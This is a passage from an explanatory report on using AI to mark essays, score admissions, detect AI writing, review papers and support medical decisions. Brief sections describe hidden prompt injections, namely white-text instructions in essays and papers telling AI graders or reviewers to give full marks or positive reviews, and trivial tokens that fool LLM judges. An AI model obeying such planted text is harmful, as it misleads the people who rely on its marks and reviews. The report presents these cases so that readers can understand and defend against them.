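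AI may also mark some groups more harshly than others. In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS used GPT-4o to score about 13,000 essays by American school students on a six-point scale. It marked about 0.9 points lower than human raters on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students, although it was not given the writers' ethnicity. The researchers could not explain the difference. Adding 0.9 to every mark would correct the general harshness but not the extra penalty for Asian American students.

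Students can also try to manipulate the model by including an instruction to award full marks in an essay, perhaps in white text that a person would not see. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested language models on judging whether answers matched a reference solution. The models often accepted a single colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". Software can strip out hidden text, but it is harder to screen for every phrase that might raise a particular model's marks.

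A further problem with coursework is that students may have written it with AI. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) argues that this challenges existing scoring systems. A scoring engine that learned to treat fluent grammar as a sign of skill may now give students credit for grammar that AI produced.

#### Teachers who check the machine's mark

Many universities respond to these problems by having an academic approve each mark. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each received a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was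 too high, both groups corrected it equally well. Deference to the AI therefore hurt students who deserved higher marks. This differs from the medical finding that wrong advice does similar damage whether it seems to come from a person or an AI.

Having the teacher and the AI mark independently avoids this anchoring but removes most of the saving. Wonkhe notes that a working paper from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, found no efficiency gain if a human properly reviews every response.

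### England's 2020 A-level grades

The best-known failure of automated grading came from a statistical model that did not use AI or mark any work. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Schools sent exam boards a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. These generous predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, so Ofqual used the model to keep grades in line with earlier years.

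For larger classes, the model mostly ignored the predicted grades. It estimated what share of a school's students should get each grade:

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of students at the school who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share of this year's class predicted to get it, based on their results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. *p* is the same prediction for the earlier classes. *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose GCSE results were available.

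Suppose every student has GCSE results, 10% of a school's earlier students got an A, and GCSE results predict A grades for 22% of this year's class and 18% of the earlier students. The model then gives an A to 10 + (22 − 18), or 14%, of this year's class. In a class of 50, that is seven students. The eighth in the school's ranking gets a B, even if her teachers are sure she would have earned an A. In a school with no recent A* grades and a typical class, even an exceptional student would usually not get an A*.

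Ranking students this way does not make sense in very small classes, so the model kept the schools' predictions for those classes and gave them partial weight in classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

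When results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades were lower than the schools' predictions, and 3.5% were lower by two grades or more. The model lowered the share of students with at least a C by about 10 percentage points among those from the poorest backgrounds and about 8 among those from the richest. Students lost university places and protested. Four days later, Ofqual and the government withdrew the model, and students kept the higher of the model's grade and their school's prediction. This removed the unfair reductions but brought back the grade inflation the model was meant to prevent.

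Teachers only supplied the ranking and exam board staff approved results in bulk, but Ofqual maintained that their involvement meant the model did not make automated decisions in the sense of GDPR Article 22. Nobody with relevant expertise reviewed a student's work and agreed with the grade. There was often no work to review on appeal either. Students could not ask for a re-mark because the exams had never taken place, and they could not challenge the ranking.

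The model worked roughly as its designers intended, producing a national distribution of grades similar to those of earlier years. That is a sensible aim for an exam system, but it doesn't help a student whose grade depends on the results of people who left her school before she took the course. An accurate essay-marking engine can also treat individual students unfairly if officials judge it only by its overall results.

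### Who may award a mark

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions (Ofqual, 2024). It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. The rule does not cover computer marking against fixed answers set by experts. Ofqual also warns against confusing statistical models with AI, so a ban on AI alone would not have covered the statistical model used in 2020.

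Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual wants evidence for each context, because marking maths differs greatly from marking English. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

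Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice BATOD passed on to teachers of deaf children in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The next change may be to the work students submit. In November, Ofqual promised in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) to propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, because it is increasingly hard to establish who wrote it.

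The rule against using AI as the sole marker also applies when teachers mark coursework for a qualification. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* notes that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, lets teachers use AI as an aid, but they must review all of the work themselves and decide the mark.

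Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, where the pressure for human marking comes from student complaints. The body that hears these complaints in England and Wales cannot overrule academic judgement, which it defines as a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argues that a university could lose this protection if no expert formed an opinion of the work. The complaints body can investigate whether an expert did so, because that is a question of fact.

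The EU allows AI marking but generally treats it as high-risk. Annex III of its AI Act puts evaluating learning outcomes, which includes marking exams, in the high-risk category, along with deciding admission to a course or school, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for cheating during tests. From December 2027, automated exam marking will have to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a student seriously affected by a mark could demand an explanation of the AI's part in it. The act exempts some limited uses, unless the software profiles people. The recitals give the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.

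### The case for machine marking and the case against

Supporters of AI marking stress its speed. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that automated scoring could return results sooner, and the Lowell official who re-marked the three essays still thought faster results would help schools plan. Software can also comment on a draft within seconds, while the student still remembers writing it. In *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, Peetz Stephens (2026) reports that experts also hope AI will give teachers more useful feedback.

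Human markers often disagree with each other, so the argument that AI is more consistent is stronger than critics sometimes allow. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites marker fatigue and standards that drift during a long session. The association, which represents the digital assessment industry among others, also cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time and passed doubtful answers to people. That figure means little without knowing the type of question, since the Texas engine agreed with humans on up to 98% of one-point answers but barely half of some essay scores. A machine also repeats its errors on every similar script, whereas the effects of harsh and lenient examiners partly cancel out across a country.

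Some objections to AI marking would remain even if the marks were accurate. Ofqual describes exams as a social contract, in which students work for years expecting a trained person to judge the result. A teacher writing in Edutopia argues that reading thousands of essays taught her how students think. If a school handed all its marking to AI, a teacher like her would have more free time but would lose some of what she learns from reading students' work.

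Machine marking is easiest to defend for practice essays, where a poor comment does little harm and the student might otherwise get no feedback. In high-stakes exams, AI could replace the second of two human markers. Double-marking 10,000 scripts takes 20,000 human readings. If an AI were the second marker, and people re-read only the 15% of scripts on which it disagreed most with the examiner, the total would be 11,500. Every student would still have a human mark that the AI had not influenced. However, this system would cost more than the present one for boards that now mark each script once, and it would not catch errors that the examiner and the AI both make.

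## AI in admissions, misconduct cases and peer review

Virginia Tech uses AI as a second marker for the four short essays that applicants write. Until autumn 2025, according to Fortune (2025), two people scored each essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Now one person and an AI system each score the essay, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). Admissions staff make the final decision on every applicant.

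If the human reader gives an essay 8, no other person scores it when the AI's score is from 6 to 10, but a second person does when the AI gives it 5. Every applicant used to get a second human opinion. Now the AI determines who gets one, though it cannot admit or reject anyone. An applicant with one unusually harsh reader is worse off than before if the AI is harsh in the same way.

The university says its researchers tested the system for accuracy and fairness. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment there, told *College Admissions News* that three language models vote on each score, and that this gave the lowest bias and the least disagreement with human readers. Voting does not remove a bias that all the models share, and close agreement with human readers could mean that the AI reproduces their biases. Better evidence would be how often the AI and the human reader disagree for each group of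 applicants, and which score the second reader supports when they do.

The University of North Carolina also uses AI to produce "data points" about applicants' essays and school transcripts. It says that trained people evaluate every application.

### A system that learned from past decisions

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a program called GRADE in 2013 to help choose its PhD students. Texas Standard reports that the department trained it on past admissions decisions. GRADE estimated how likely the committee was to admit each applicant. Faculty still made the decisions, but the committee could spend less time on applicants with very high or very low scores. GRADE's creators reported in 2014 that it had cut the number of full reviews by 71%.

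A program trained this way predicts which applicants the committee would have admitted, and they may not be the ones who would do well in the PhD. If past committees undervalued applicants from certain universities, an accurate GRADE would undervalue them too, and would still score well when compared with the committee's decisions.

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but did not announce this until December, after the physicist Yasmeen Musthafa criticised the program on Twitter. The department said it was aware of "the potential to encode bias" into such systems, according to a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database. Inside Higher Ed reported that few people had heard of GRADE before then, so for seven years most applicants had no reason to ask how it had scored them.

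### Applicants who use AI

Admissions officers now also have to judge essays that AI may have written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI, but for 56% of applicants in the 2025 round, a detector classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written.

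The programme did not screen essays with a detector, yet applicants with AI-written essays did worse. After adjusting for about 400 other application features, the researchers estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in the 2023 and 2024 rounds. In a separate experiment, five admissions officers rated essays lower when they suspected AI. The detector classified half of all the essays in the experiment as human-written, including about a third of those the officers thought were probably AI-written. Some applicants who wrote their own essays may therefore have lost marks because of a suspicion nobody told them about.

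### How an AI-text detector works

A detector of AI writing gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the passage a student seems to have copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. Others are AI models trained on examples of human and AI writing. A detector flags a text if its score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text.

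Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Student-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 students with a flagged essay, 18 (17%) are innocent. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the same detector would flag 18 of those and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. A university rarely knows how many essays AI wrote, so it rarely knows what share of its flagged students are innocent.

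Universities often decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning they ask whether the student more likely than not broke the rules. In the table, a flagged student is 83% likely to have used AI, so a flag alone seems to meet that standard, but a panel that relied on it would punish all 18 innocent students who were flagged.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays at random, a student who wrote 40 of them during a degree would have a 55% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors are probably less random, because a student whose style resembles AI writing is likely to be flagged repeatedly.

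### Recent error rates

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag much less than 2% of human writing. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%). By the rule of three, zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The passages came from only 99 people, all established writers, so the rate for students could be higher.

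The detectors also caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt. When the AI imitated a particular author's style after seeing five of their passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its texts, and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. A student could give an AI their own old essays to imitate.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions decide what rate of false accusations they can accept and then adjust each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of their four detectors that still caught AI text reliably. It also worked on text from StealthGPT, one of the "humanizer" programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection. However, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged 4% or less of AI-written research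 abstracts after a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, had rewritten them. A detector that works against one humanizer may therefore fail against another.

Karr and colleagues also asked an AI to improve the prose of abstracts that people had written. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the results and Pangram 64% to 80%, though neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–2015. The flags were correct in the sense that AI had changed the wording. But such editing would not be misconduct at a university that lets students polish their English with AI, and the score does not show who had the ideas, so more accurate detectors would not solve the problem. Karr and colleagues had told the AI to rewrite the text, and correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

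### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023, researchers found that several AI detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributes this to the non-native speakers' limited vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable. The detectors flagged fewer of the non-native essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary.

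Later evidence is mixed. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, replied that its detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero on admissions essays written before ChatGPT. At its strictest setting, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants, and it flagged international applicants no more often than Americans. When the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident results, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold.

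Free detectors can be far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Depending on the detector, the share of papers flagged ranged from almost none to all. After professional editors improved the English, some detectors rated the papers more likely to be AI-written and others less likely. A finding of bias, or of no bias, therefore applies only to the detector and settings tested, so a lecturer who pastes an essay into a free website cannot rely on the good results for GPTZero.

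Evidence on autistic students is thinner. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing* describes only anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake their style for AI.

### Exam monitoring

Remote monitoring software records students through their webcam and microphone during an online exam and flags moments that look suspicious, such as a second face, a voice, a long look away from the screen or a switch to another window. An invigilator or lecturer can then watch the flagged moments.

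A student who looks away during a monitored exam may be reading notes or just thinking. There is little independent evidence on how often monitoring software is right. In a small test at the University of Twente in 2021, 30 students sat an exam monitored by the program Proctorio, and six cheated at the researchers' request. Proctorio flagged none of the six. In a 2022 study, Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that another program flagged students with darker skin more often, possibly because it had trouble detecting their faces.

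Even a simple, accurate record can mislead. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. Its *Academic misconduct* (2023) describes a student whose log-in records showed an online exam finished in under four minutes. Some classmates with similar times admitted that they had seen the questions in advance, but this student said that staff had suggested a quick way to do the assessment. The OIA upheld the student's complaint. No AI was involved, but an AI flag would raise the same difficulty, because a recorded time or movement does not show the reason for it.

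### From flag to finding

The OIA's *Casework note* sets out how a university should handle suspected AI use. It should tell the student in writing what it suspects and why, and share the detector's report. The university, not the student, has to prove its case. The panel should consider the software's limits alongside other evidence, such as notes, drafts, earlier work and an oral examination (viva) on the essay's content. It should also consider whether disability or a first language other than English could explain the writing style, and give reasons for its finding and penalty.

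Other evidence, such as drafts, can greatly reduce the share of innocent students among those accused. Suppose 80% of the 18 innocent students in the earlier example can produce convincing drafts, but only 10% of the 90 who used AI can fake them. If the panel clears everyone with convincing drafts, about four of the 85 students still accused are innocent, or 4% instead of 17%. A second detector would help less if it reacted to the same features of a student's style as the first.

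Universities do not always follow these steps. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whom a panel found guilty after Turnitin flagged an assignment. The university said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but in the transcript the student mentioned only looking up synonyms on Google. The university's rules said it would ask for drafts, but it did not. It also did not consider whether the detector might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint but accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

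In another OIA case, an autistic student got a mark of zero. The panel had compared the essay with the student's other work without sharing all of that evidence, and had not properly considered the student's plans and notes. The same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as genuine. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

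#### What courts have decided

An American court dealt with a similar case, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), in January 2026. Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for an essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. Two other detectors that his parents used gave it 0%. According to the judgment, the professor reported Newby, and the university's integrity officer issued a finding against him. The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but the officer had written in the notice that the professor had found Newby responsible. Each had treated the decision as the other's, so Turnitin's score had more influence than either may have intended.

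The judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Adelphi had ignored the results from the other two detectors and denied him an adviser, and the officer who issued the finding had also handled the appeal. The judge did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy, so the case does not prevent a university from using a detector in a fair procedure.

Universities win some of these cases. Ali (2026) reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. The case also involved fabricated references, which anyone can check by looking for the cited works. Other disputes never reach a court. Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that in October 2026 a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully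 appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

Some universities are giving up AI-detection software. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, Y94 reports, citing internal documents. A senior official called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals. The university has since dropped Turnitin's detector. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts. The University of Melbourne kept the detector and says it does not treat a flag as proof, but students, tutors and advocates told the student union, UMSU, that the line between the two is often unclear in practice.

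### Peer review

Researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. AI could write a review of a paper's strengths and weaknesses, which editors may use or ignore, or it could decide by itself whether to accept the paper. None of the major conferences described here lets AI make that decision, but they differ on how much it may help with reviews.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) barred one group of reviewers from using language models and allowed another to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to. ICML rejected the 497 papers these reviewers had submitted as authors, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also penalized their co-authors, even if they had done nothing wrong.

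Another conference, ICLR, required reviewers to disclose AI use in 2026 and held them responsible for the result. Pangram estimates that AI wrote 21% of the conference's reviews (15,899) entirely and had some part in more than half. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high figure, but its program classified no ICLR reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024), estimated that a borderline ICLR paper was about five percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of its reviews had AI assistance.

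Funders worry about confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes a grant application into a chatbot gives its ideas to an outside company. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and the National Science Foundation told them not to upload proposals to unapproved tools. The publisher Elsevier adopted a similar rule for journal manuscripts. In Spain, the "la Caixa" Foundation has tested an algorithm that identifies weak research proposals and suggests removing them before peer review. This is closer to making a decision than writing a review with AI is, because reviewers may never see the proposals the foundation removes.

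#### The AAAI-26 trial

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence tried official AI reviews in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and made no recommendation.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits.

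Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. On average, they rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, in finding technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, which were focusing on minor issues, making technical mistakes and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI review useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

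People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so their enthusiasm or hostility toward AI may have affected the ratings. The conference also gave every paper an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews helped it accept better papers.

In a separate test that did not depend on opinions, the researchers had an AI insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The review system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a language model given a single prompt. It found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which matches survey complaints that the AI judged a paper's importance poorly. Human reviewers did not take the test, so it does not show whether they find more errors than the AI.

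#### Hidden instructions

Authors can hide text in a paper to try to manipulate an AI reviewer, just as students can in an essay. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some papers included instructions in white or tiny text for AI systems to give only positive reviews.

Some authors defended the hidden instructions in their papers as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author if the reviewer's AI follows it. A conference that runs its own AI reviewer can scan papers for hidden text first. It has no such control when a reviewer secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot, and that reviewer's review usually includes a score.

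#### Rejecting papers that AI wrote

Detectors can lead to a paper's rejection more directly than AI reviewers do. The NeurIPS conference restricted the use of AI in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. After screening submissions with a detector and analysing its reliability, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 papers (18.4%) without review and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written papers, at most about five of the roughly 970 submissions would be false positives. ICLR is more cautious and uses detectors only to choose papers for people to examine, according to r02b's *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

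### Notice, reasons and appeal

| | Admissions scoring | Misconduct cases | AAAI-26 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | Virginia Tech announced it; Texas applicants mostly did not know | Student should receive the detector's report | Label on every AI review |
| Reasons | Applicants rarely learn how readers scored an essay | Panel should explain its finding and penalty | Authors can read the whole review |
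| Chance to respond | Usually little | Hearing, appeal, then an ombudsman or court | Reply before the final decision, if the paper passed the first phase |
| Final say | Admissions staff | University panel or officer | Senior committee members |

Students accused of misconduct have the most formal protection, because the university has to prove its accusation. Newby could take the university to court over a finding even though the only formal sanction was a plagiarism workshop. An applicant may lose a university place because an admissions officer marked them down for sounding like AI, and never learn why. At AAAI-26, authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could read the AI review but could not respond to its mistakes before the decision.

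European law only partly closes these gaps. The AI Act's high-risk list covers admissions but not peer review, and its wording on cheating during tests may not cover a detector that checks coursework. GDPR Article 22 could cover an admissions score if staff relied on it heavily enough. A system like Virginia Tech's would be harder to challenge under that article because a person scores every essay.

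## Ethical tests for delegating judgement

Trials can measure how often a retinal camera or a marking engine makes mistakes, but they cannot determine how many mistakes are acceptable or whether a patient or student may still insist on a human decision. Writers on ethics have proposed several tests for answering these questions, and a system can pass some and fail others.

### Performance

People go to a clinic mainly to get well, and most care less about who or what makes the diagnosis. If software does at least as well as the people who would otherwise decide, delegating the decision leaves patients no worse off on average. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2023) set an important threshold for AI at being at least as good as the average physician in the field. They think perfect accuracy is unachievable in practice.

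A doctor and a program can have the same average error rate but harm different patients. Suppose each misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100, with only 2 patients in common. Switching to the program spares 3 patients and harms 3 others whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. The result of the test also depends on the outcome measured, since a program may match doctors at spotting tumours without helping anyone live longer.

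In exams, the standard depends on how many people mark each script. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the automated grading of law exams, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the essays and not from the markers. If one marker has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar markers has

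*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.58, averaging two markers' scores gives a reliability of 0.73, and averaging four gives 0.85. A program as reliable as one professor would therefore match a university that marks each script once, but not one that averages two marks. Without a program, practice essays often go unmarked. Nagl notes that law students get little feedback before their exams, although individual feedback measurably improves their grades.

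### Explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler but less accurate model without evidence of some compensating benefit. London wants trials to establish which tasks a system does well, and doctors to use it only for those tasks.

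In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if doctors respond to it well. Doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand, or misinterpret its results, so a less accurate but clearer system could do more good. The evidence for this is mixed. In the trial with American radiologists, GPT-4's reasoning did not noticeably help them reject its wrong answers, though written reasoning from a chatbot differs from a model simple enough to inspect.

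Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to unexplained decisions even when they are reliable, because a doctor who cannot explain a decision gives less respectful care. Chan would allow such decisions only when the patient's situation is dire or the doctor can confirm the result independently. The comparison with lithium also has a weakness, because a psychiatrist can explain why a particular patient should take lithium by citing the diagnosis, the trials and the side effects, even without knowing exactly how the drug works. A doctor using a black-box program may have nothing to cite except its past accuracy.

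Rich Caruana and colleagues inspected a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and found that it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care, some patients with asthma could have died as a result. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the error would be using it for a different decision. That is fair, but somebody still has to notice that the decision is different, and an interpretable model makes this easier.

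London's argument also relies on an independent check, such as a biopsy that confirms a diagnosis. An essay grade has no equivalent check, so a student has a stronger claim to reasons, which accuracy alone cannot satisfy. Nagl explains that German examiners must give law candidates the essential reasons for a grade, though not for every point. The public seems to draw a similar distinction. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that members of two citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

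Software can also generate an approximate explanation after the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify what they do. Such explanations are less useful to a student who wants to appeal a grade, because the stated reason for a C may not be the actual one.

### Responsibility

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. The argument in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* runs roughly as follows:

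1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for that case.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

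One of the paper's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies and is meant for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. A healthy patient who is wrongly told they have cancer can hardly blame the programmer for choosing the less dangerous error. Having an expert check each result would not solve the problem, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

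The second premise is weaker for a device like IDx-DR, whose code was frozen for its trial. The maker cannot say which patients the program will misdiagnose, but does know roughly how many. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistic does not rule out errors, but people routinely accept responsibility for statistical risks. A hospital that offers an operation with a 2% death rate cannot predict which patients will die, but it still has to justify offering the operation.

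Critics of the gap therefore propose that, before anyone uses the system, a person or organisation with the power to limit it and switch it off should agree to answer for its errors. Whoever agrees has a duty to explain an error to the patient and to prevent the next one. The agreement also settles who pays, which is a matter for liability law, but it does not make anyone blameworthy for a particular missed cancer. The arrangement fails if the named person has no real control, as when prescriptions are issued in a physician's name and nobody reads them.

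Universities can create a responsibility gap even without a learning machine. At Adelphi, the professor and the integrity officer each treated the finding against Orion Newby as the other's decision. German law tries to prevent such gaps by requiring examiners to read and evaluate each script personally.

### Values

Of two patients with the same cancer, one may want to live as long as possible, while the other would give up some time to avoid severe side effects. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) argues that treatment software can choose between these aims before the patient has expressed a preference. The paper's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave doctors a list of treatments ranked by disease-free survival. Doctor and patient could discuss the list, but its order already reflected the aim of living as long as possible.

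Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months of life, 10 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives 18 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. If the patient values a month with side effects at a fraction *w* of a good month, A is worth 14 + 10*w* good months and B is worth 16 + 2*w*. A is better only if *w* is above 0.25, but a program that ranks treatments by survival puts A first for every patient.

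McDougall proposes making such software "value-flexible" rather than keeping it out of clinics. It would find out what the patient wants and rank the treatments accordingly. That might improve on current practice, since doctors often fail to ask.

A reply, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objects that this argument doesn't distinguish advice from decisions. The objection has some force against the Watson example, because a patient can reject Watson's first choice, but none against software that acts alone. Even a yes-or-no test contains a value judgement, because its maker has decided how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case of disease.

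Marks also reflect values. A mark scheme that gives 40% for structure and 10% for originality implies a view of what the course is for. In *Machine Grading and Moral Learning*, the philosopher Schulz (2014) calls grading a morally significant act that computers cannot perform, because grading well requires understanding what people are for and how to educate them. The essay was about software that predicted marks from features such as keywords, but its point about purposes also applies to newer systems. One reply is that professors disagree about the purpose of education, and a published mark scheme may treat students more fairly than a professor's private philosophy.

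A mark scheme can still be too narrow. German law examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on such answers, so a grader's agreement with examiners on ordinary scripts is weak evidence of how it would treat an original one.

### Consent and contest

A competent adult may refuse an operation, and Ploug and Holm have argued that patients should also be able to refuse diagnosis by AI. Their defence is partly political, because patients may have reasonable worries about AI's future role in society and refusing lets them act on those worries. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this political defence, because someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was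 reasonable. The right's legal status is uncertain. Van Kolfschooten found that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

Patients who refuse AI lose whatever benefit it offers, and their refusal does nothing to correct its errors. The clinic must still keep staff who can do the work without it. If it screens 5,000 people a year and 2% refuse the software, a person must read about 100 sets of photographs, or two a week, which is probably too few to stay in practice. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns language models, recommends that clinicians respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, and explain consequences such as a slower review. It does not argue that hospitals must run a complete parallel service without AI.

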